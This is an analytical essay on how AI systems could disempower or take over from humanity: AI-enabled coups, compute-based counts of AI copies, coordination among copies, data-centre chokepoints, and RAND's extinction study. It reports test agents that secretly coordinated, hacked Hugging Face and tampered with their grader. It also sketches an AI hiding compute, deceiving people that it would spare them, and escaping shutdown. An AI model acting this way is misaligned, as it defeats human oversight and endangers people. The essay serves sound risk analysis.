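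Retired people are another possible counterexample. They do little paid work but have great political influence in many democracies because they vote. So people can keep power after the economy stops needing their labour, at least if the institutions that count and enforce their votes keep working. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people run those institutions today, and that automation would change this too.

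*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions gradual scenarios more generally because they assume that AI would keep advancing without interruption while people lost power. That is far from certain, since millions of people who had lost their jobs might vote for limits on AI, strike or sabotage data centres while their cooperation still mattered. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that gain from automation to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against such limits.

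A deliberate seizure of power could happen much faster. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators now need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their policies. A small group with AI systems better than top human experts at planning, weapons development and hacking might not need either. A head of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company could seize power this way, and the paper suggests they could do so even in an established democracy.

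They describe three dangers. A leader could order AI systems to be loyal to him personally, where human staff might have refused. Someone who helped to build the systems could give them a secret loyalty. Or a few people could have the most capable AI to themselves. In each case, the conspirators would avoid the defections that the British faced in 1857 and Marcos faced in 1986, because they would rely on machines that followed their orders.

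The AI might still endanger the conspirators. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use other humans to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it would then be well placed to take power for itself. Pizarro likewise offered to fight for Atahualpa, and Cortés's allies found after their victory that Spain ruled them too.

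No government has yet replaced most of its soldiers or workers with machines, so the evidence for both arguments remains indirect. Davidson and his co-authors propose acting before that happens, for example by checking AI systems for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and making sure no small group has sole use of the most capable ones. People would also have more power to demand such rules while governments still needed them as soldiers and workers. But they would have to act now to prevent a loss that might be years away, and each could hope that someone else would do it.

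## Would humans outnumber AI?

A government that wanted to replace its soldiers and workers with machines would need a great many of them, and so might an AI that wanted to defeat eight billion people. But an AI has no fixed headcount. It is a program, and any suitable computer can run a copy, so the number running at one time is

copies = available computing power / computing power that one copy needs

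The power one copy needs depends partly on how fast it runs. The same chips might run fifty copies at the speed of human thought or one copy at fifty times that speed.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Once training finished, the same computers could run copies of the AI. The computation used for training would be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could instead run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the number would fall to 30 million.

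### Counting with today's chips

Karnofsky had to guess how much computing power a future AI would use. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI made a similar calculation for an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.

Epoch estimated that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Together, these could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 needed between 100 and 600 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word), so this was enough for roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch also made an estimate from usage. About four billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, come to 16 trillion tokens, and other software that used the model added about a quarter as many. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

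The harder step is deciding how many tokens are worth a day of human work.

| What counts as one worker | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| A person thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 doing a day's software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 doing a day's software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |
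| A computer as powerful as a human brain | – | about 100,000 |

The two middle rows are based on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour. The last row is OpenAI's computing power divided by 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common guess for the brain's speed. The highest figure is 800 times the lowest, although all four describe the same company in the same month. Epoch's final estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 400,000 and about 300 million. The estimate covers only work that GPT-5 could do, which excludes much of what people do.

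Counting copies gives a different number. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, includes a guess that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. If Epoch's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day is right, each copy would have been writing 1,100 tokens a second, which is implausibly fast for a chatbot. At least one of the two estimates is probably far off.

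OpenAI also had only a small part of the world's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, manufacturers have sold AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. If all of them ran GPT-5 as OpenAI's did, Epoch's 7 million workers would become about 220 million. But Epoch AI thinks the companies building the most advanced models probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so an AI from one company could run 220 million workers only if it took over computers belonging to many others.

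The newest estimate, from Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), is a projection based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that currently limits how many AI chips can be made. Li and Bye multiply the number of chips that the supply from 2025 through 2027 would allow by the number of agents each chip can run. With the most capable models of autumn 2026, these agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so this equals about 33 to 170 million agents running at once.

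With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. By that measure, AI could match the whole human population using chips made by the end of 2027. The choice of model alone changes the estimate more than tenfold. Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could delay the chips' use, and that equal hours don't mean work of equal quality. An agent can also accomplish more in an hour than a person, because agents often work much faster.

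Headcounts leave out speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million AI copies at 50 times human speed. On work that divides neatly, they would get as much done as 50 million copies at human speed. The million fast copies would do better on work whose steps must follow one another, such as planning a response to an attack, because they would have the equivalent of 50 days to think for each day that people had. They could not speed up a chemical reaction or a ship, however, and none of these estimates includes any capacity for physical work. People have about eight billion pairs of hands, so an AI with as many workers as there are people would still be far behind in physical work until it had robots or human helpers.

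### How fast each side can grow

Raising and educating a person takes about two decades, but a developer can copy a trained AI as soon as a computer is free to run it. *If Anyone Builds It* infers that once a million copies of an AI would be able to take over, a million copies would soon exist. That seems right for any model that companies sell, since they would already be running it at that scale for customers.

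Copying AI software costs almost nothing, but each extra copy needs chips and electricity. Once the existing chips are busy, AI numbers can grow only as fast as people build more computers or find ways to run each copy on less hardware. Both have been happening quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It was then drawing 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. The human population is growing at less than 1% a year, a rate at which it would take more than 70 years to double.

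The number of AI agents can grow faster than computing power because newer systems run agents more efficiently. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

If OpenAI had 7 million digital workers in October 2025 and the number grew 4.6-fold every year, they would outnumber the world's 8.2 billion people in less than five years. Starting from 400,000 workers, the bottom of Epoch's range, it would take six and a half years, and starting from 300 million, just over two. The large uncertainty about how many AI workers exist today therefore shifts the date by only a few years, for the same reason that a thousandfold larger population doesn't last much longer in a steady decline. The growth rate again matters more than the starting number. If the number grew 2.6-fold a year instead,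 starting from 7 million, it would take about seven and a half years.

Growth at such rates can't last indefinitely. Epoch AI notes that companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so if spending kept multiplying, it would soon take up a large part of the world economy. More efficient models could keep the number of copies rising for a while even if spending levelled off. People probably still do more total work than AI today, but it would be unwise to assume they will in 2035.

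### When a growing AI population crowds people out

A large AI population could crowd people out even if it never planned to harm anyone. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao modeled this mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They treat AI systems as a population under natural selection, in which the systems that get copied most become the most common.

In the model, an AI "instance" is a fixed amount of computing power, and instances that share the same underlying model form a lineage. A generation of AI lasts between three months and a year. Each instance either spends everything it earns on making more instances or spends a share *c* of its earnings on providing a service to people. Lineages that provide services therefore grow more slowly, and competition should eliminate them.

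What can save them is a shared failure. In each generation there is a chance *p* that something goes wrong with every instance in a lineage at once, such as a flaw in the model they share. People then help instances to recover, and they prefer to help the ones that served them. Serving people works like an insurance premium, which costs a little in good years and pays out in bad ones. If people give no other rewards and always identify the right instances, the lineages that grow fastest in the long run spend a share *f* of their activity on serving people, where

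*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *a*

and *a* is the AI's own ability to recover divided by the ability that people can lend it. If the formula gives a result below zero, *f* is zero, and if it gives one above one, *f* is one.

With *p* at 2% and *c* at 10%, an AI that can't recover by itself would devote 20% of its activity to serving people. That share would drop to zero once its own ability to recover reached about a fifth of what people can provide, long before their help stopped being useful to it.

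The model then asks whether people's own numbers rise or fall. Human population growth has a natural rate, to which AI services add and self-interested AI activity subtracts. Both effects get stronger as the number of AI instances per person rises. If there is no upper limit to these effects, people can keep growing among ever more AIs only if *f* is above

*h* / (*b* + *h*)

where *b* measures the benefit of services and *h* the harm from other activity. If the two are equally strong, AI must spend at least half its activity on serving people. The 20% in the example is not enough.

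Under these assumptions, human numbers dwindle toward zero if *f* stays below the required level and AI can also outgrow people without their help. They can't dwindle to zero if AI needs people to recover from failures, because as people became fewer, each failure would do more lasting damage to the AI population and the pressure on people would ease. This is the argument that the stronger side needs the weaker, but in the model that protection could also disappear. Lineages might repair themselves because that took fewer resources than serving people, or the AI population might grow until the help people could provide was spread too thinly to be worth earning.

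In one version of the model, greater human numbers help because more people can give more help, which makes serving people more worthwhile and lets the human population grow. But a decline is self-reinforcing in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that began identically and differed only in when failures occurred. In 52% of them, humans got onto the growing path within ten human generations. In one run, five early failures held AI numbers down long enough for people to get ahead, while in another with only one early failure, the human population dwindled.

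People also have to keep checking which systems deserve help. Checking takes time and money, and people who leave it to others get the same benefits, so the free riding that weakens revolts could weaken this defence too. Penalties for badly behaved systems aren't a complete substitute, because inspectors make mistakes. If they penalise some well-behaved instances, a harsh enough penalty makes faking good behaviour more profitable than behaving well. In one of the model's examples, penalties work only if they cut a badly behaved instance's growth by between about 12% and 56%.

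Nobody has measured *p*, *c* or most of the model's other quantities, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also assume that self-interested AI activity reduces human population growth, without modelling how. The assumption might hold for a farmer who loses land to a data centre, but a society can become richer and safer despite a lot of self-interested activity, as human economies have. The model is most useful for showing that AI's dependence on people protects them only while people reward the right behaviour. It has no variable for who makes decisions, so even its best outcome, in which both populations grow without limit, is compatible with humans losing control completely.

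### Do copies act together?

Billions of copies would give an AI little advantage if they worked against each other. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* suggests that copies could cooperate without even communicating, because each would know that the others reason just as it does. People who oppose a feared government often stay at home because they can't tell what their neighbours would do, whereas an identical copy could predict the other copies' actions much more easily.

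But copies running today have different instructions, information and users. If two rival companies use the same model to negotiate a contract, the copies are supposed to work against each other. Whether copies would join forces against people is therefore an empirical question, and some evidence on it became available in 2026.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Lo and Zhao add that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling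 or tampering with the system that graded them.

The agents were not trying to take power, and about 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack. But nobody had told them to cooperate, and the testers had tried to keep them apart. Hundreds of human strangers would usually need a leader, a shared grievance or a lot of time to organise something similar. The case is good evidence that copies can coordinate on a large scale when they have the same goal, but much weaker evidence that they would share a goal such as defeating humanity.

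Copies of an AI are easy to coordinate because they are alike, but for the same reason they share the same faults. If people found an input that reliably made one copy shut down, it would probably work on a million others, just as one faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers. A company that has the AI's files can also look for such weaknesses in advance by running the AI in a sealed computer and trying thousands of approaches, whereas no general has had an exact copy of the enemy commander to practice against.

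An AI adversary could reduce the danger of shared faults by using several different models, which would be harder to defeat all at once but perhaps less ready to cooperate with each other. It could also correct a fault in every copy as soon as people began to exploit it. People would therefore have limited time to exploit a shared fault, and would do best to use it against the whole AI population at once.

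### The buildings that AI depends on

AI copies also depend on the same places to run. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63% at the beginning of 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Most AI computing power is in large data centres, which need huge amounts of electricity and are hard to hide.

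Production is even more concentrated. An advanced AI chip needs processor parts made in the most modern factories, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and special packaging that joins them. Epoch AI found that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging in 2025. Three companies make nearly all of the memory, and one, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced processors. Since every chip needs all three, a shortage of any one limits how many chips can be made. An AI population that lost a few factories could not replace its chips as they wore out, whereas people can raise children almost anywhere.

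In this respect humans are the dispersed side, and Karnofsky agrees that people could cut AI numbers drastically by shutting down a few places. He expects an AI to prepare for this by getting control of some computers that people could not or would not turn off. It might rent them through human allies or use a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work.

The AI might not need many chips. Epoch estimates that 480,000 H100s could run 7 million workers, or about 15 per chip. If people shut down 99% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 150,000 could still run about 2.2 million workers as good as GPT-5, and more if the AI had learned to use chips more efficiently. As with the possums and goats, removing 99% would not be enough if the rest could recover. But the AI would need new chips to recover, so people who held the factories could take longer to find the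 last machines.

The larger difficulty is that people might not shut AI down in time. A handful of companies could turn off most of the world's AI, but they earn their income from it, and hospitals, banks and armies increasingly rely on it. If an attack were obvious, the companies might agree within hours to turn it off. If an AI caused only ambiguous trouble while it gathered resources, each company would have good reason to keep its own machines running and wait for its rivals to shut theirs down first.

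### Can many people out-think a stronger mind?

Even if AI copies came to outnumber people, people might hope to make better decisions by pooling what they know. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority votes between two answers, one of them right. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right and that voters' mistakes are independent. If that chance is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty of being right. If it is below one half, the majority approaches certainty of being wrong.

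| Voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | almost always | almost never |

A thousand people who are each slightly better than a coin toss could therefore beat an expert who is right 95% of the time. But a capable adversary could undermine both conditions. It could choose questions on which most people's intuitions are wrong, where a larger crowd would be more likely to get the answer wrong. It could also mislead everyone in the same way. If one false report fools all the voters on a tenth of the questions, the majority will be wrong on at least a tenth of them, however many people vote.

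Milder dependence does more damage than one might expect. When people estimate a quantity, such as how many machines an enemy has, and somebody averages their answers, *n* people whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. With ρ at 0.1, a hundred people are worth about nine, and eight billion are worth ten. People who read the same news, or ask the same chatbot, could easily have errors that correlate more closely than that. Reducing ρ to 0.01 would raise the value of the eight billion from ten people to a hundred, which no increase in population could do.

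The formula also applies to AI. Copies of one model given the same information tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them may judge a question hardly better than one does. People's different languages, jobs and experiences could give them an advantage. An adversary could respond by consulting several models, although in the programming experiment by Ron and colleagues, even models from different developers often went wrong in the same places.

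A 1999 chess game pitted many weaker players against one stronger one. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team had a day to vote on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he found it very hard, and he later called it the greatest game in the history of chess.

The World played far better than its average member because it did more than count opinions. Four young players recommended moves, and one of them, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, combined analysis from strong players and a busy online forum. From the tenth move to the fiftieth, the World always played her recommendation. Having many participants helped mostly because someone was more likely to find a good idea, which Krush could then check and explain to everyone else. This is a best-shot contest,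 in which one person's discovery is enough if others can recognise it.

The arrangement also had weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. The forum was public, so Kasparov could read his opponents' plans. One participant claimed to have cast extra votes for the World's 51st move, when the vote went against Krush's advice. The team had also come to rely on one adviser, Krush, and one website. Near the end, her recommendation for one move did not appear in time, and the voters chose a weaker move.

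In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, faced a much larger team of more than 143,000 people on Chess.com. The team again had a day for each vote, and after about six weeks it forced a draw by repeating the position. The game was freestyle chess, which begins with the back-row pieces in a random order, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. In 2024 the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a team of nearly 70,000.

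Possible outside help makes it hard to tell whether the draw shows that a crowd has caught up with the best individual. By 2025 a free program on a phone could beat any human player. Chess.com forbids players to consult such programs, but nobody could have watched 143,000 people, and a few users with good suggestions might have influenced the rest. A draw is also easier to get than a win, and the World could choose safe moves throughout. The game is better evidence that a large group with plenty of time can avoid blunders than that it can out-think a stronger opponent.

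The longer a contest lasts, the harder it is to avoid a blunder. If one failure is enough to lose, a team that finds an adequate answer to 98% of its opponent's threats has about a 36% chance of surviving 50 of them. A single opponent that is right 99.9% of the time would have about a 95% chance of surviving the same number. Greater numbers help most when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a chess combination or a fault in a program. They help less when experts disagree, the evidence is ambiguous and only the outcome will show who was right.

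Both chess champions also agreed to wait a day between moves and to play by the rules. An adversary thinking at 50 times human speed would have no reason to wait for a vote. People could respond faster by asking AI systems for advice, as chess players ask engines. That could be the best use of their numbers if those systems were really on their side. Karnofsky thinks an AI attack would be most dangerous if the systems people turned to for help had joined it.

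## Would an AI takeover have to kill everyone?

An AI that controlled the systems people turned to for help could defeat humanity while almost everyone was still alive. Killing everyone would be much harder. RAND's 2025 study covered only extinction, and its critics think this makes its conclusion misleading.

### What RAND found

Michael Vermeer wrote the full report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which an AI would clearly be able to cause human extinction. They examined three methods an AI might try: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They would have rejected the hypothesis if any of the three had clearly been enough.

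Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that there are too few to target everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland.

The team was less sure about disease. Vermeer's figure of more than 800,000 survivors is for a disease that kills 99.99% of people, which in effect assumes that everybody catches it. If 1% of people avoided infection, 82 million more would survive. Communities would cut themselves off once they recognised the danger, so an AI would have to reach them in some other way. According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

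Heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The researchers called it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they could not say how AI would be instrumental in it. People can move away from places that bombs hit and avoid one another during an epidemic, but they all live in the same climate. Numbers and dispersal therefore protected them best against nuclear weapons and least against a change to the whole environment.

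Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, and that it would fail without all four of the following:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running without people

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. But an AI whose only goal was control would not need two of them. It would not need a goal of killing people, or the ability to survive without them, because it could leave people running its power stations, as human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled.

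### Control can come first

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, makes two main objections. One is that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods humans have already thought of. This objection is reasonable, but it can't show that a fourth method exists, and a reader complained that the Observatory should have described one.

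The other objection is that an AI could take control without killing everyone first. People who seize power by force usually need only to show enough strength and disable enough of their opponents' ability to resist. An AI might not need much force if it could shape what people believed through the media, or steal money and hire people to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

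The same reader replied that RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction, and that the Observatory was changing the question. The answer was that control makes extinction easier, because a ruler can order some people to kill others or have them build weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides needed no advanced technology.

RAND's narrow question was legitimate, and showing that control is easier to get than extinction doesn't prove its answer wrong. But Vermeer also argues against shutting down AI development, because people should not give up its benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He weighs those benefits only against the risk of extinction. People could also lose control of their future in ways that RAND did not study, so its findings aren't enough to determine whether the benefits are worth the risk.

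### Why the Netherlands surrendered

The Observatory's main example is the Dutch surrender of May 1940, but its figure of 1,150 deaths needs correcting. DutchNews' *First official list of victims of Rotterdam bombing published after 82 years* (2022) reports that that figure covers every raid on Rotterdam from the first day of the invasion, and that 711 people died on 14 May, the day of the surrender. The figure also leaves out deaths elsewhere in the country. The National Library of the Netherlands' *May days 1940* puts Dutch losses in the whole campaign at about 2,300 soldiers and 1,500 civilians, or one person in 2,400. This is about three times the Observatory's rate, but still a tiny share of the population.

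The bombing was also only part of the reason the Dutch surrendered. *Spare Them the Fate of Warsaw!* (Postma, 2019) reconstructs the decision hour by hour. Germany had invaded on 10 May and taken most of the country. By 13 May the queen and the cabinet had left for England, and General Henri Winkelman had full military and civil authority, with instructions to keep fighting but avoid unnecessary losses. On the morning of 14 May the Dutch position was "critical but not hopeless". German troops had stalled at Rotterdam, and their commanders wanted a quick end so they could concentrate on France.

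That morning the Germans threatened to destroy Rotterdam unless it surrendered. The city's commander, Colonel Pieter Scharroo, asked for a signed ultimatum, and while the two sides were still talking, German bombers destroyed the centre. The German general at Rotterdam had tried to call them off, but his message never reached them. Scharroo surrendered the city that afternoon, mainly because he feared that Amsterdam, The Hague, Utrecht and Haarlem would be bombed next.

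Winkelman could still have fallen back to positions around The Hague. But after the Germans issued a similar ultimatum for Utrecht and dropped 4,000 leaflets on the city, he ordered his forces to lay down their arms. In his proclamation, quoted in Osprey Publishing's *The Dutch Surrender to Germany*, he gave the bombing of Rotterdam and the threat to Utrecht as reasons, and also mentioned the enemy's superior modern weapons.

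Postma concludes that the bombing and the threats led to the surrender that day, but only because the ground invasion had so weakened the Dutch. The National Library says the main defensive lines had already been breached, and notes that historians still argue about why the defeat came so fast. If the lines were about to collapse anyway, the bombing only made the surrender come sooner.

Even so, the example supports the Observatory's main point. Germany sent about 150,000 soldiers against a Dutch army of about 280,000 and won in five days with far better aircraft and tanks. Germany also had a much larger population than the Netherlands, so it could have sent more soldiers. Almost the entire Dutch population was still alive when the army stopped fighting, and the deaths that might have followed in Utrecht influenced the decision to stop more than the deaths that had already happened in Rotterdam.

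Humanity might not give up as quickly. Winkelman surrendered because he thought it would save lives. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would gain nothing by surrendering. An AI that wanted control would therefore have good reason to convince people that it would spare them, even if it secretly planned to kill them later.

Winkelman could also surrender on behalf of nine million people, whereas nobody can surrender for all eight billion people in the world. An AI might have to coerce or deceive many governments, some of which have nuclear weapons, and those that held out could encourage the rest to resist. But it could probably deal with most of them later if it first won over the few that controlled the most important weapons, factories and computers.

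### How few survivors could restore the species?

Genetics suggests that Vermeer's minimum of a few thousand survivors is about right, and perhaps cautious. In a population where *N* adults have an equal chance of contributing to the next generation, chance removes about

1 / (2*N*)

of the inherited variation in each generation. With ten such adults, the population loses about 40% of its variation in ten generations. With 50 it loses about 10%, and with 1,000 only half a percent. Losing variation makes inherited diseases more common and leaves a population less able to adapt. Conservation biologists have long used 50 as a rough minimum for avoiding serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 for keeping enough variation in the long term.

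These figures count only people who have children, and assume that family sizes vary only by chance. Real groups include children and older people, and some couples have far more children than others, so a few thousand people might count as only about 1,000 in the formula, which is still enough. A smaller group could also recover if it grew quickly, because the losses shrink as *N* rises. About 400 settlers were enough to populate New Zealand.

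Small groups also face ordinary bad luck. If a group has only four children, there is a one in eight chance that all are the same sex. One bad harvest or boat accident could kill most of the adults who know how to farm or deliver a baby. Contact with other groups reduces these dangers, since people can find partners, trade seed and learn lost skills. But contact can also spread disease and might lead an adversary from one group to the next.

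Tristan da Cunha, an island in the South Atlantic, shows how hard it is for an isolated community to be self-sufficient. Its roughly 240 people descend largely from about 15 early settlers, and asthma is unusually common among them. They farm and fish, but ships bring their fuel and medicine. When a volcano erupted in 1961, everyone had to leave, which was possible only because the outside world could take them in. A refuge meant to restore humanity would need food and seed for several years, tools that its members could repair, and enough people of childbearing age. A submarine can keep its crew alive and hidden for months, but it has no farmland and may have very few women aboard.

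Recovery would also be slow. A population of 3,000 survivors growing by 1% a year would take about 580 years to reach a million. Humans could survive as a species without their old technology, but they would need it to take back control from an AI.

### After the first blow

A single attack would have to kill almost everyone to leave too few people. Killing 99.9999% of 8.2 billion people would still leave 8,200, and getting below 1,000 would require killing about 99.99999%. Each further tenfold cut in the number of survivors would require the adversary to find people who are harder to reach than any it has found so far.

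What happened next would therefore matter more. Suppose 820,000 people survived in 4,100 groups of 200, and each group had only a 1% chance of lasting. If their fates were independent, about 41 groups would last, and there would be practically no chance that all would die out. But if crops stopped growing everywhere, every group would die out once its stores ran out, however many groups there were. An adversary could also search for the groups and attack them repeatedly, which reduces even a large number of groups surprisingly fast.

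Some evidence suggests that a small population could survive if nobody was hunting it. The genus *Homo* survived ice ages and volcanic eruptions with a tiny fraction of today's population. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate, based on that record, that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year, or less than one in 8,700 over a century.

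The RAND researchers are more pessimistic. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, they warn that even a viable population of survivors could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". Prehistoric people knew how to find food without shops, farms or fuel, whereas most survivors of a modern collapse would have to learn. The danger would probably be greatest in the first few years, while they were still learning and the adversary was still looking for them.

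An AI might also kill the remaining people without looking for them. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* considers total extinction a very high bar, even for several catastrophes at once. But the AI scenario it links most directly to extinction involves a highly capable system that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale and is indifferent to whether people survive. This would be closer to what farmers did to the Rocky Mountain locust than to a war. An AI that covered the land with power plants and factories, or let their waste heat warm the oceans, could make the planet uninhabitable for every hidden group at the same time.

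### Estimates of the danger

The largest organised attempt to estimate the probability of these outcomes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants were 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in predicting near-term events) and 80 experts on various risks, who made forecasts, debated them for months and revised them. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

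The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so its figures include some cases in which the species could recover. Participants also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of people within five years. Superforecasters put it at about 2% and AI experts at 12%. A takeover that killed hardly anyone would not count as an extinction or a catastrophe under these definitions.

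Forecasters who predict elections well may not do as well with such distant and unusual events. The participants barely changed one another's minds, and they made their forecasts before ChatGPT appeared. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This suggests that they expected slower progress than has occurred, though it doesn't make them wrong about extinction.

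In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for reference classes, or groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. The most heavily weighted class is the arrival of a species much more intelligent than those already present. Others include earlier inventions, known extinction threats such as asteroids, and product defects.

The estimate from the species class depends heavily on judgment. About half of all species of large animals died out in the millennia after humans spread around the world. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has caused such extinctions. Dividing 50% by the eight species of great ape gives about 6%, and dividing it by the 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would resemble the arrival of humans would use 50%, while someone who expects it to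 have no more effect than a typical new primate species would use 0.1%.

Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff gets an average chance of extinction by 2070 of about 0.03% to 4%, depending on which of two averaging methods he uses. The ordinary weighted average is 3.75%, and high values dominate it. The geometric average, which gives more influence to very small values, is 0.03%.

Freitas-Groff's averages for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control by then are 16% and 26%. The 16% figure probably contains an error, because one of the averages used to calculate it is 30.5%, which is below the smallest value it is supposed to include, 34.3%. Both figures are expected shares, not chances of a takeover, and AI could control resources in ways that benefit people. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and intends it as a starting point. Its most useful result is that AI control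 looks much more likely than extinction with either average.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked in 2025 what would happen if misaligned AIs, those working against their developers' intentions, had already seized effectively all power. He estimated a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years, and expected about half of the people alive at the time of the takeover to die because of it. To get there he considered three causes separately:

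- Industrial expansion, which might destroy the conditions people need to live, has about a 15% chance of causing extinction.
- Killing people to make the takeover easier or safer adds about 5%.
- An active wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, adds about 4%.

If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die. Multiplying that by the 75% chance of avoiding extinction, then adding the 25% chance of extinction, gives an expected death toll of about half of all people. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and almost every number in them is a personal guess. But he breaks the estimate into parts, so readers can see which guess they disagree with.

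| Source | What it estimates | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
| Freitas-Groff | AI causes extinction by 2070 | 0.03–4% |
| Freitas-Groff | Share of humanity's resources AI controls by 2070 | 16–26% |
| Greenblatt | Extinction, if AI has taken over | 25% |
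| Greenblatt | Share of people who die, if AI has taken over | 50% |

Greenblatt's figures look much higher mainly because they apply only if an AI takes over. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, his 25% would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction, close to the estimate from the tournament's AI experts. People who agree about what an AI would do after a takeover can still give very different overall estimates if they disagree about how likely a takeover is.

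Other well-known risk estimates combine extinction with loss of control, so they cannot be used to work out how many people would die. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century, but existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited in *Extinction of the human species*, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome, depending on the wording of the question.

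### Why an AI might spare people

Greenblatt notes that killing people may not help an AI seize power. Leaders of coups usually try to avoid bloodshed, because killing makes enemies and may provoke resistance. An AI that was steadily gaining influence might do best to keep things calm. It might also want human allies for a time.

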